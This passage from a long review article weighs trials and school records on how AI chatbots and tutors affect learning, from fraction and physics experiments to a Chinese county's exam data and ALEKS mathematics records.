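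Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that people who rely on these tools as "a crutch" may never build the skills they need to use them well. A simpler explanation for the lower exam scores is that GPT-4 sometimes got the problems wrong and misled pupils. Deming rejects this explanation because the tutoring version had all the correct solutions and still produced no gain. But errors may still have contributed to the loss, since the two chatbots differed both in accuracy and in how freely they gave answers. To separate these causes, researchers would need a chatbot that gives answers freely and is always right.

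### Ten minutes with correct answers on request

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments. They gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got the correct answer.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to problems with three steps. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same three problems without help. Participants could press a button to skip any problem. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the team treated skipping as giving up.

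The second experiment repeated this with a short test at the start. The third replaced fractions with reading questions from SAT practice materials. The table gives the results for the final unaided problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (307 people analysed) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a starting test (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
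| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the effect. The team left out people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with GPT-5 could meet that minimum by asking it for answers. The exclusion rules removed 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the control group lost its weakest members. The second experiment fixed this by screening people before they saw the chatbot. The gap in solved problems shrank from 0.42 SD to 0.19 SD, though a gap that large would still occur by chance only about 2% of the time if AI had no effect.

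People did somewhat worse when working alone after a few minutes of correct help. The evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker. It is clear in the reading experiment, but in the better of the two fraction experiments, a difference in skipping at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

The experiments also provide little evidence about novices. Most American adults learned fractions at school, and the team excluded participants who couldn't do the easy ones. The people who worked alone had refreshed an old skill by doing 11 or 12 problems, while many of the others had done none, so a lack of recent practice might explain most of the gap without any change in character. The test came minutes after the help, and nobody checked whether the difference lasted until the next day. The paper's warning that such effects could accumulate over years of daily use is reasonable,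 but these experiments can't confirm it.

In the second experiment, scores varied with how people used GPT-5. The 61% who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%, and the 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%. These groups had similar scores on the starting test, but that test had three easy problems and could have missed real differences in ability. Like the people who asked for hints, the Turkish pupils with the tutoring version did about as well as their control group.

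### A tutor built around a physics lesson

In a study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, a tutor based on GPT-4 outperformed active learning, in which students solve problems in class with an instructor's help. *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring* (2025) stresses that this is a strong comparison, since active learning has itself beaten ordinary lectures in decades of research.

The 194 physics undergraduates each studied both ways. Some used the tutor one week while the others went to class, and they swapped the following week. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis, lays out the data row by row, with a test before and after each lesson for every student. This design compares each student with themselves, so it doesn't matter much if one group had better physicists. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* summarizes the result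 by saying that students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and reported more engagement and motivation.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, Kestin's tutor followed a lesson and a sequence of questions that the instructors had planned. They wrote step-by-step solutions into its instructions so that GPT-4 didn't have to work them out, and told it to reveal one step at a time. The trial therefore shows that students taught an expert's lesson by GPT-4 can outscore students in a good class on a test of that lesson. Someone who opens ChatGPT to learn about surface tension has no such lesson, and has to decide what to ask, in what order and when to stop.

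### Correcting a mistake step by step

Kestin's tutor combined many features, so it is hard to say which ones helped students learn the physics. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested two candidates: explanations of the learner's mistakes and questions that lead the learner to correct them.

Participants began with a problem about a farmer who has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, where the river side needs no fence. They had to write the equation that links the two dimensions, *x* + 2*y* = 200. The 470 people who got it right did not continue. The 400 who got it wrong and finished the session practised three related problems, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence whose sides cost different amounts per foot. They sketched each one, typed an equation and got feedback.

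Participants were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw only the correct equation, and another also saw a standard explanation and a diagram. A third group saw all of that plus two or three sentences about their specific mistake, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model. The last group chatted with the same model, which had the solution but was instructed to withhold it and ask questions instead, a method called Socratic tutoring. If a participant had not produced the correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave it.

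In one exchange, the problem gave 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side of length *x*, and a participant typed *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked what the full perimeter would be with no gate, and the participant gave 2*x* + 2*y*. The tutor asked how the gate changes this, and the participant removed a whole side. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet of it, and the participant gave 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. Conversations like this ended in a correct answer after 131 of the 206 mistakes (64%).

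A test followed immediately, without feedback. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one was again about the missing side in the river problem, and a challenge question combined several features.

| Feedback after each attempt | Minutes of practice | Harder versions of the practice problems | Missing side | Combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right equation only | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
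| Plus a standard explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| Plus an explanation of the learner's own mistake | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Socratic conversation | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups on questions that resembled the practice. Chance alone would produce a gap that large 4.8% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. Asher and colleagues had predicted no gain, so they are unlikely to have searched the data for one. The Socratic group showed no sign of an advantage on the other two kinds of question.

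The Socratic group also took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the other groups might have caught up if they had spent those six extra minutes on more problems. However, the Socratic group found the session 0.39 SD less frustrating than the explanation groups did, and people who enjoy practice may do more of it. They also felt 0.52 SD better prepared for the test, about twice their actual advantage on it.

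The results for explanations are more surprising for anyone who learns from a general-purpose chatbot. Such a chatbot can explain your own mistake to you well and immediately, but here that had no detectable benefit over a standard explanation, and explaining the right answer didn't reliably beat showing it. Under cognitive load theory, beginners should have benefited more from explanations. Asher and colleagues suggest that true novices may not yet know enough to use an explanation, and that comparing their own equation with the right one may teach them as much.

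Prior knowledge didn't change the effect of any kind of feedback on the test scores. However, everyone had failed the river problem, so those with "more prior knowledge" had only earned partial credit for a near miss. The experiment didn't test whether Socratic questions would help or hurt someone who was already good at such equations.

### When pupils have to ask for the help

Asher's tutor stepped in after every answer, whether or not the learner wanted it. Most tutoring chatbots respond only when pupils write to them, and pupils often don't. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the free learning site Khan Academy, for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The schools used it in daily remedial mathematics, set to coach pupils rather than give answers. Pupils with access gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what Khan Academy's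 practice exercises achieve without AI. According to Asher and colleagues' summary of the usage data, the typical pupil wrote to Khanmigo on only a third of the days they practised, and pupils used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried giving pupils a reason to ask an AI tutor for help. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga practised mathematics on the same website, some with an AI tutor that avoided giving answers and some without one. The site required some pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and let others proceed more freely. Pupils who needed three in a row couldn't get far by extracting one answer, because they still had to solve the next question alone.

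After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. On a test about a week later, pupils who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised than pupils with the rule alone. That gain was only marginally statistically significant, and the rule by itself didn't clearly help. The gain was small, but it came from a single class period, and few other results in this field measure retention in ordinary classrooms.

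### Trials of the study modes

The study modes that companies now build into their chatbots fall somewhere between plain GPT-4 and these tutors. They include instructions on how to teach, but no lesson, checked solutions or rule about when to move on.

OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT's study mode on more than 300 college students, in sessions of nominally 40 minutes before each exam. It reported a gain of about 15% in microeconomics, though it was still analysing the data, and an unclear result in neuroscience, which it attributes partly to technical problems that cut into study time. The students' participation didn't depend on how they did in the exams. These results are a modest basis for confidence, because only one of the two was clear and OpenAI sells the product. The company has since begun a larger study in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, over several months.

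Google's evidence is stronger, but it supports using Gemini as part of a classroom method. *Teaching with Gemini* reports that teachers in the Sierra Leone trial set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs at each device and led a discussion afterwards. Under those conditions, pupils sought direct answers in only 5.0% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, 61% of people working alone with GPT-5 mainly wanted answers.

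In the Sierra Leone trial, stronger pupils gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of mathematics skill a pupil started with. Since the average gain was 0.258 SD, a pupil who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD.

*Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes a British trial of Google's LearnLM with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils helped by LearnLM succeeded on 66% of later, harder topics, compared with 61% after help from a human tutor and 56% after fixed hints. Human tutors supervised the model, though, and approved 76.4% of its messages with little or no editing. A pupil using Gemini at home has no tutor to correct the messages that need more editing. Claude's learning mode seems to have no published trial of this kind yet.

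### Whole courses

Most of these trials lasted between ten minutes and a few weeks, and the researchers often chose the exercises. In a university course, students decide when to consult a chatbot and what to skip because they have one. The largest trials of whole courses reach opposite conclusions.

#### A course assistant at Maryland

Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the University of Maryland planned to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and that its provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted to test it first. In autumn 2025, 15 of 30 instructors were randomly chosen to add it to their courses. Liu and colleagues at Maryland, a different team from the one that ran the fraction experiments, followed 2,379 undergraduates. The assistant used GPT-4o and searched course materials each instructor had selected.

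In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses, including those matched only with similar courses, the loss was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. Homework scores didn't improve either, whereas plain GPT-4 had temporarily raised the Turkish pupils' scores. The loss in final grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

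Students with the assistant also did less in the course's online system. They viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). Their recorded participation, which covers discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. Some of this is harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for a deadline doesn't need to open the course page. But asking the assistant about a discussion post doesn't earn credit for it. Only 0.7% of requests asked for feedback on the student's own work.

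The fall in participation could explain part of the fall in grades. Where posts and quizzes count towards the grade, students who stop doing them lose marks even if they know just as much. Instructors also graded their own classes and knew whether they had the assistant. With only 30 instructors, a few harsh graders in one group could shift the result. The trial is good evidence that an official assistant can draw students away from a course, but weaker evidence about how much less they learned.

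#### Instructors who build their own

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors decide what the AI should do. The team includes Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu from the Turkish trial. Over three semesters, they worked with 55 classes and about 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. They randomly assigned each class to introduce its AI tools immediately or a term later.

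The instructors built coaching chatbots that asked questions, tutors that set practice problems, and simulations in which students interviewed imaginary managers. The researchers compared how much exam scores had changed from earlier years in classes with and without the tools. They used only exams that students sat without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with the tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Recorded engagement didn't change.

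This is the best result so far for AI in real courses, and the exams are a more convincing measure of learning than Maryland's final grades. Li, Bray and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to fit the tools to their students. But the control classes were taught as before, so the trial compares a redesigned course with an unchanged one. An instructor who spends weeks writing practice problems and thinking about where students get stuck might improve exam scores without any chatbot. The researchers say they can't tell which of the tools worked.

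Maryland's instructors also had some freedom, but most requests to their assistant were for information, explanations or solutions. In the 19-university trial, by contrast, nearly half the comments about what students valued mentioned practice and exam preparation. This difference in use could explain much of the difference in results, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

In a smaller comparison at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one section of an economics course could use ChatGPT and similar tools under guidance, and another couldn't use AI. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports more engagement and confidence in the AI section but no gain on exams. The sections had 29 and 28 students, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in the 19-university trial.

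#### Telling students how to use it

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, distinguished between using an assistant and using it well. He built an assistant in ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a Chilean university, using ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and exams. About 300 students took part in two randomised trials in late 2025.

Before the midterm, some students got three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51%, but their midterm grades were 0.05 SD higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Before the final exam, a new draw selected about half the students to get three different emails, which told them to treat the assistant as a tutor, work through problems step by step with it, ask it for practice questions and feedback, and check its answers. Their final exam grades were 0.22 SD higher,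 and the share who passed rose by about 13 percentage points, from 65%.

Among the business students, whose exam had both written and multiple-choice questions, the gain came entirely from the written ones. Both sets of emails raised chatbot use by the same amount, so more use doesn't explain the gain. The emails about tutoring may have helped partly as study advice, as Gallegos acknowledges, since practising and checking your answers is useful even without a chatbot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41 SD.

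Contractor and Reyes describe a University of Nottingham trial with similar results, in which Franco and colleagues (2026) gave 572 students a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice. Students who could use ChatGPT as they liked did about as well on an unaided test as those who could only browse the web (0.09 SD higher). Students who also had brief written guidance on using ChatGPT to learn scored 0.86 SD higher. Both ChatGPT groups used the same chatbot, but an effect this large from brief guidance needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

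### What instructions to the chatbot can and cannot repair

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, because a company, a teacher or the learner can add them to any chatbot. The main evidence that they work is the Turkish trial, but teachers in that trial also gave the chatbot correct solutions. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from withholding answers and how much came from the chatbot having correct ones.

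Chatbots also follow teaching instructions imperfectly. *EduWild* (2026) tested ten chatbots that teachers had set up for their classes, with 200 college students playing the part of learners for about eight minutes each. For half of the students, each reply passed through an extra layer of instructions meant to keep the chatbot to the teacher's plan. With this layer, the chatbots skipped the planned structure in 32.2% of conversations instead of 43.9%, but gave away the answer too early in 9.8% instead of 6.0%. The increase in early answers may be due to chance.

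Better models will probably follow instructions more closely, but that won't solve the problem of students resisting guidance. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that, when a chatbot offered guidance instead of answers, 49.0% of students ignored it, 20.8% reworded their question to get around it and 18.3% demanded the answer. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), a trial of programming assistants with 132 students, counted how many turned to another chatbot during the experiment. Of the 30 students whose assistant asked Socratic questions and could see the problem, seven (23%) did so, compared with 9% to 15% of those using the other versions. Seven students is a small number, but anyone with a phone can do the same, and students can turn off a study mode.

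An assistant that refuses to give answers can also waste students' effort. When the Socratic assistant couldn't see the problem a student was working on, students sent it about 11 messages per problem, roughly twice as many as with the other versions. Some of those messages probably just explained the exercise, which is unlikely to help students learn.

Instructions can change the help a chatbot gives, which seems to be enough to prevent most of the harm from plain answers. But they can't make anyone attempt the problem first, and the gains in these trials mostly depended on something else that did. Asher's practice program took the student's equation before the tutor said anything, the Chattanooga website didn't let pupils move on until they had solved three problems in a row, and the teachers in Sierra Leone ran the lesson themselves.

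People studying alone have to choose the harder way of studying themselves. Willingham doubts that students will do so regularly, and the finding that 61% asked GPT-5 for answers supports his view. The Chilean and Nottingham students did better after brief advice, but they had exams or a supervised session to keep them following it. Deming cites a promising trial of a program that turns on AI help only after the learner has submitted a solution. A learner can follow the same rule with any chatbot by writing down an answer, however bad, before asking.

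## Long records of real students

Students in a trial know they are being watched, but at home they use chatbots however they like, often for years. To study that use, researchers have turned to records that schools and learning websites already keep. These records cover far more students than a trial can, but the students weren't randomly assigned to use a chatbot, so researchers need another way to separate its effect from everything else in students' lives.

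### Comparing changes

The usual method is *difference-in-differences*. Suppose half the pupils in a school start using a chatbot in January, the other half never do, and everyone takes an exam in December and again in June.

| | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using a chatbot | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Never used one | 72 | 74 | +2 |

In June the users are 12 points behind the other half, but they were already 2 points behind in December. Their own scores fell 8 points, but the June exam may have been easier, since the other half's scores rose 2. The method subtracts the other half's change from the users' change, −8 − 2, and estimates that the chatbot lowered its users' scores by 10 points.

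That estimate is right only if the users would also have gained 2 points without the chatbot. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*, and nobody can observe whether it holds. Researchers can make it more believable by checking whether the two groups moved together in earlier months, but this won't reveal a problem that starts when the chatbot use does. Suppose several users had a parent move away for work in January, and that this alone would have lowered the group's average by 4 points. Without the chatbot the users would have scored 68 in June, so its true effect was a loss of 6 points.

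### One Chinese county over thirty months

The largest study of this kind is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a fairly poor inland county of more than a million people in central China. The local education bureau supplied monthly closed-book exam results in every subject and scores for weekly homework. Pupils did the homework on a digital platform that recorded when they opened and handed in each assignment.

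In late June 2025 the bureau also asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The most popular tools were Chinese general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Pupils started using AI at different times, so the team compared those who started in each month with pupils who never did, over the same period, and then lined up the results by months since the start. Before they started, the future users scored only about 0.2% higher on exams than the others, and the two groups' scores moved together. The table shows the changes that followed, relative to the average score of pupils who weren't using AI.

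| Measure | Which AI users | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months after starting | From 64 to about 45 minutes |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% |
| Entrance exams | All users in June 2025 | −5% to −7% |
| High-school entrance exam | Two years or more after starting | −24% |
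| University entrance exam | Two years or more after starting | −18% |

The monthly exams test recent lessons, so a pupil who stops doing homework soon does badly on them. The loss on these exams grew for about six months and then levelled off. The entrance exams cover several years of material, much of which recent users had learned before they started using a chatbot, so the loss on those exams took about two years to reach its full size.

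By June 2025, entrance exam performance had fallen by 24% and 18% among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, and by 5% to 7% for the average AI user. People often quote the two largest figures without saying whom they describe. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, presents them as declines in overall performance. On the monthly exams, the team estimates that AI had lowered the average of all the county's pupils, including non-users, by 9.9% by the same date.

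#### Why 1.4 standard deviations is really about half that

Strömberg and colleagues also express the 20% fall as 1.4 SD, which would take a pupil from the middle of the county to about the 8th percentile. Few effects in education are that large, but the score is each pupil's average over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than single scores because a pupil who is strong in maths is often weaker in geography. On a scale where the average non-user scores 100, the SD was 14.7 points for the averaged score and 26.2 for maths alone.

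The 20-point fall equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), using an SD of 14.7. Most trials test one subject and divide by the spread of scores in that subject, which is wider. In maths, scores fell by 22 points and the SD was 26.2, so the fall was 0.84 SD, which would move the middle pupil to about the 20th percentile. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the 1.4 figure "extraordinarily large" and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria. The loss is more than four times that gain using the 1.4 figure, and nearly three times using the maths figure.

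#### Signs of outsourcing

The evidence that pupils outsourced their homework comes from how long they took, since nobody saw what they typed. Pupils who didn't use AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81% of those who had used it for more than five months did. Their homework scores were about what a chatbot would get on similar questions, and their exam scores were very low. Half of these longer-term users took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers count as full outsourcing.

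The loss also grew with reported AI use, from about 5% on the monthly exams for pupils who reported an hour a week or less to about 30% for those who reported five hours or more. This fits the idea that outsourcing caused the loss, although pupils who are losing interest in school may also turn to AI more.

The third of pupils who started with the best marks lost 24%, while the bottom third lost 16%. In Sierra Leone and at Middlebury, however, stronger students gained more from a chatbot. Both findings could hold if strong pupils get more out of whatever they do, because they would then learn more from a good explanation and lose more by giving up homework that had been working for them.

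### How far to trust the Chinese result

The doubts about the 20% figure are about the data and the assumption of parallel trends, not chance. With this many pupils, the margin of error is less than one percentage point either way.

The weakest data are the starting dates. Teachers asked pupils to look up when they had registered with each app, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that wrong dates can't have produced the result. If the dates were too late, scores would have begun falling before the reported start, which didn't happen. Dates that were too early would only make the loss seem to build up more slowly. This is mostly convincing, but a pupil whose marks had slipped might, in hindsight, date their AI use from about that time, which would make the start and the fall line up too closely.

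Some of the earliest dates are hard to believe. One group the team tracked reported starting in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Doubao didn't appear until August 2023. The pupils with the earliest dates had the largest five-month loss in the records, about 25%. They may have misremembered or used some earlier tool, or their scores may have fallen for another reason. This problem affects the entrance-exam results most. Anyone with two years of use by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, when very few pupils had, so the losses of 18% and 24% come from a small group with the least trustworthy dates. The monthly-exam result is based on many more pupils, including the wave that began in September 2024.

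Pupils also chose when to start, which could distort the results. Gabriel Demombynes, who wrote the World Bank's commentary, notes that in parts of China many children live apart from parents who have moved away for work, and their marks tend to drop. If some of them turned to a chatbot when their parents left, the effect of the parents' absence would be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI ever lost more than 20% within six months, so family trouble on its own seldom does this much harm. Demombynes accepts that such shocks probably played a very minor part, and that the true loss could be somewhat smaller than 20%.

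The 20% loss looks out of proportion to the time saved, which was only about 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of the time these pupils spent studying. The team suggests that homework teaches more per hour than other study because it makes pupils retrieve what they know. It also suspects that pupils outsourced smaller weekday tasks and then followed lessons less well because they had missed the practice. Both explanations are plausible, but the records aren't enough to confirm either.

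Pupils reported using AI most for maths (66%) and English (55%), while 30% to 40% used it for each of the other subjects. But the largest losses were in social sciences such as politics and geography, at 27% on average. STEM subjects fell by about 22%, English by 17% and Chinese by 9%. If outsourcing work in a subject were the only thing harming learning in it, English should have fallen more than the social sciences. Perhaps subjects that depend on remembering facts suffer more from each skipped assignment. Or perhaps something more general that came with chatbot use, such as time spent on a phone, contributed to the losses.

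The chatbots' age matters less than it seems, because the Chinese models Qwen-72B and Ernie Bot 4.0 already answered around 90% of ordinary school questions correctly in tests from the period. Pupils who copied slightly better homework from a newer model would still skip the practice.

The loss may be shrinking, though. Pupils who reached their fifth month of use in early 2023 had lost about 25%, compared with about 16% for those who reached it in June 2025. The team found that the loss shrank similarly within a single group of early users, and concludes that pupils or teachers were adapting. However, that group is the one with the October 2022 start dates. Even if the early figure is too high, 16% after five months is a large loss. The records also stop before study modes became a standard feature of the big American chatbots.

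All of this happened in one county, in a school system built around two exams, where pupils spend 42 to 44 hours a week in class and on their main homework. Demombynes calls for similar studies elsewhere. Until someone does one, the existence of a loss is more certain than its exact size.

### The pupils who kept up their homework time

Some AI users kept spending 50 minutes or more on each assignment. Among pupils who spent between 50 and 65 minutes, users and non-users did about equally well on exams. The users had higher homework scores, so they were probably using AI for some of the work. They were not unusually able, since their marks before they started using AI were close to average.

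Several commentators see these pupils as good news. Miller (2026), in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*, concludes that using AI needn't reduce learning. The economist Roman Sheremeta (2026) goes further, writing of the study in *Economics of Everyday Life #3*, "The tool was not the variable. The effort was." The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* similarly reports that AI does damage mainly when it replaces a pupil's own thinking.

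Riley, an education writer who has long argued that chatbots automate the thinking pupils are supposed to do, rejects this reading because so few pupils fit it. Strömberg has told him that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, and each did so in only one month. Riley also thinks that comparing only pupils who studied for the same amount of time removes the study's main finding.

The second point is stronger. Before chatbots, pupils in this county hardly ever finished their homework in under 50 minutes. The chatbot let them hand in good work with little effort, and most users did, so the drop in effort is an effect of the tool rather than a separate cause. Comparing only pupils who still worked as long as before shows whether a chatbot harms those pupils, but not how it affects a typical pupil who gets one.

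Riley has a weaker case on rarity. The 20 pupils at 75 minutes are an extreme, but after five months of use 19% of AI users were still taking 50 minutes or more, a large enough minority to be worth understanding.

But these pupils were affected too. Six months after starting, no AI user took more than 65 minutes, while the average non-user took 64, so the careful users were taking about as long as the quicker non-users. Among non-users, those who spent less time also scored lower on exams. Careful users who had been average pupils therefore probably slipped a little, and the study's summary reports "small learning losses" for them. In any case, like the Turkish pupils with the tutoring version, they earned better practice scores but knew no more afterwards.

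Strömberg and colleagues warn that the link between homework time and exam scores may not be causal. The careful users may have had stricter parents, or known more about how to learn with a chatbot. If stricter parents explain the link, supervised homework would help the other 81% too. If knowing how to learn with a chatbot explains it, an extra twenty minutes with one might achieve nothing, and pupils would need the kind of advice that helped the Chilean students.

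### American mathematics records

A second study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, avoids the problem of remembered dates by using records from ALEKS instead of asking people about AI. ALEKS is a mathematics website with more than four million students a year, from fifth grade to college. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the paper with four employees of McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS.

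The study compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires reading a plot and moving points on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students became faster at mathematics for some general reason, they should have sped up on both kinds, but if they were pasting problems into chatbots, they should have sped up only on the word problems.

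After ChatGPT's release, students spent steadily less time on word problems compared with graph problems. After eleven quarters the drop was 31.3% for high-school students and 26.9% for college students (95% confidence interval 19% to 34%). It was 9.0% for middle-school students, and there was no detectable change for fifth-graders, perhaps because younger children work under closer supervision. An older trend can't explain the fall, because the time high-school and college students spent on word problems had been rising slightly before ChatGPT.

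Colleges also use ALEKS placement tests to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but didn't change in supervised ones (interval −3% to +3%). This is good evidence that students hadn't become quicker at word problems and that many of the unsupervised students were getting help.

#### What students remembered

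Rismanchian's team examined whether this affected learning by looking at students who took the placement test, practised on the website and then retook the test. The website normally picks questions to suit each student, which would distort a comparison across years, so the team used only the one question in thirty that it assigns at random. That left 6,698 answers to 66 questions from supervised tests between 2020 and 2025.

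By the end of that period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that students used to get about 80% of these word problems right under supervision, which is odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd describes the change as a drop from 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%, far more than the study's estimate of 25%.

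A five-point fall is modest, and the sample is small enough to leave the size of the fall uncertain. The 95% interval for the odds runs from 0.56 to 0.98 times their earlier level. Starting from 80% right, that means a drop to somewhere between 69% and just under 80%. The team also repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time randomly shuffling which questions counted as word problems. These shuffles produced an effect at least as large 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when the team shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. The two figures fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence for a loss is fair rather than strong.

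In the same analysis of unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right instead rose by 85%. Rismanchian's team argues that only AI can explain a rise without supervision together with a fall under it. But the two changes could have different causes. The rise shows fairly clearly that students used chatbots during unsupervised tests. The fall could come from something that hurts word problems in particular, such as weaker reading, and graph problems wouldn't reveal that. Skipped practice is still the more likely explanation, because study times dropped for exactly the kind of problem that students later got wrong.

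However, the link between the study times and the supervised answers is indirect because they come from different students, so nobody can follow one person from a pasted problem to a wrong answer months later. The team also did not observe anyone using AI.

Four of the authors work for McGraw Hill, and Rismanchian has been an intern there. The company sells practice that a free chatbot lets students skip, so a finding that chatbots harm learning is convenient for it. Not all of the findings flatter the company, though. ALEKS judges what students have mastered from the answers they enter, and the team concludes that copied answers can earn credit for knowledge a student doesn't have. The team offers its anonymized data on request, which would let outsiders check the analysis.

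The method may also stop working soon. Newer models read graphs and can operate a web browser, so a student in late 2026 may be able to give both kinds of problem to a chatbot. If students get faster at both kinds together, the comparison would no longer detect any change.

### Assigned homework and chosen study

One study relies on what pupils remembered about their AI use and the other did not observe AI use at all, but both found that students finished homework sooner and then did worse on the same material under supervision. The declines are also roughly compatible in size. A drop of five points from 80% is about 6% fewer correct answers, compared with the 9.9% fall in the Chinese county's average, and both figures include students who never used a chatbot. The trials with unrestricted chatbots had found the same pattern within hours or weeks, and the records suggest that it continues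 for years in ordinary schoolwork.

Homework scores have also become poor evidence of what a student knows. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework scores, a higher homework score went with a lower exam score. Their teachers were unlikely to notice, because each teacher usually saw only one subject, and falls of that size in one subject are fairly common even among pupils who don't use AI. Strömberg and colleagues recommend that parents and teachers watch how much time pupils put in, and that schools give more weight to supervised exams.

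It is much less clear what these results mean for someone who chooses to learn a subject. The Chinese pupils and the ALEKS students were doing assigned work, and a chatbot let them get the marks without the effort. An adult who wants to know how vaccines work benefits from a finished answer only as far as they understand it. Neither study recorded conversations, so researchers can't separate students who asked for explanations from those who asked for finished work, as was done with the Middlebury undergraduates.

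The Chinese pupils gave up part of a demanding routine of set exercises, and their loss reflects how much that routine had been teaching them. The adult asking about vaccines has no such routine to give up, so a chatbot could teach that person something while setting a ninth-grader back a good deal.

The records also do not show whether students picked up false beliefs, since a low exam score can come from a false belief or from not knowing the answer. To settle these questions, researchers would need years of test results from people who studied by choice, and such people seldom sit exams. Exams for language certificates and amateur radio licences are among the few they do sit, and results from before and after 2022 could show whether self-taught candidates have been doing better or worse.

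## Studies comparing novices with experts

Under the heading "AI helped students close an expertise gap", OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment that measured only how students performed with AI assistance. A chatbot could close the gap with experts when people use it without closing the gap when they work alone. For example, a new employee who has never studied bonds could use a chatbot to produce a memo on rising interest rates that reads like an analyst's, but be unable to explain without the chatbot what the rise means for a ten-year bond.

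### First-year students and a marketing problem

Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management at Bocconi University in Milan. In November 2025, during an ordinary class, the students wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could reach more alumni and sell more to them.

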